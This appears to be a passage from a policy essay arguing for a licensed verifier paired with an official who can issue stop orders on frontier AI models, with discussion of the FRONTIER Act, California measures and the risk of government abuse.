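The fear that governments will abuse their powers is well founded, given the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic. Layered oversight can reduce the risk of abuse if different governments and private bodies hold the powers, because no single official can then both invent a danger and keep a model switched off. But layered oversight increases that risk if every layer answers to the president. The law should also let officials halt a model without letting them dictate its opinions, customers or military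 uses.

Finally, strict rules might drive developers abroad. To move, a developer would have to relocate its researchers and find enough chips and electricity, and it would still have to obey American and European law to sell in those markets. It would be unlikely to move to avoid a ten-day halt, but repeated halts of several months might persuade it to. Contracts can bind a developer overseas more easily than a state regulator can. None of this restrains a foreign company that was never under American control, which is a reason to keep halts short and to seek similar rules in other countries.

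### If only two instruments are feasible

The best two instruments to build first are a licensed verifier with secure access and an official with the power to issue stop orders. A verifier alone can only warn, and an official who knows nothing about a model will stop it too late or at random. Liability law works without either, but victims can use it only after the harm.

These two instruments form a chain, so they amount to one safeguard. If each works 80% of the time, independently of the other, the pair works only 64% of the time:

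0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

A second, equally reliable source of information would raise that to about 77%. A second body able to halt the model would then raise it to about 92%.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far, partly because it relies on licensed verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. He is right that fixed standards would become outdated. But the House of Representatives' bill puts the Commerce Department in charge of both the verifiers' licences and the stop orders, so one unwilling Secretary could disable both. An automatic suspension after a verifier's referral would avoid this.

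If Congress does not act, California could require a verifier itself and let its attorney general ask a judge to order a halt. This would be slower than a federal order but would not depend on the president. The main threat is preemption, since the July version of the FRONTIER Act would displace state rules on outside auditing. A federal bill should therefore leave both California measures in place until the federal verifiers are working.

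The easiest addition to either pair is probably a second source of information. California could extend SB 53's protection against retaliation to all of a developer's technical staff and the members of its safety committee.
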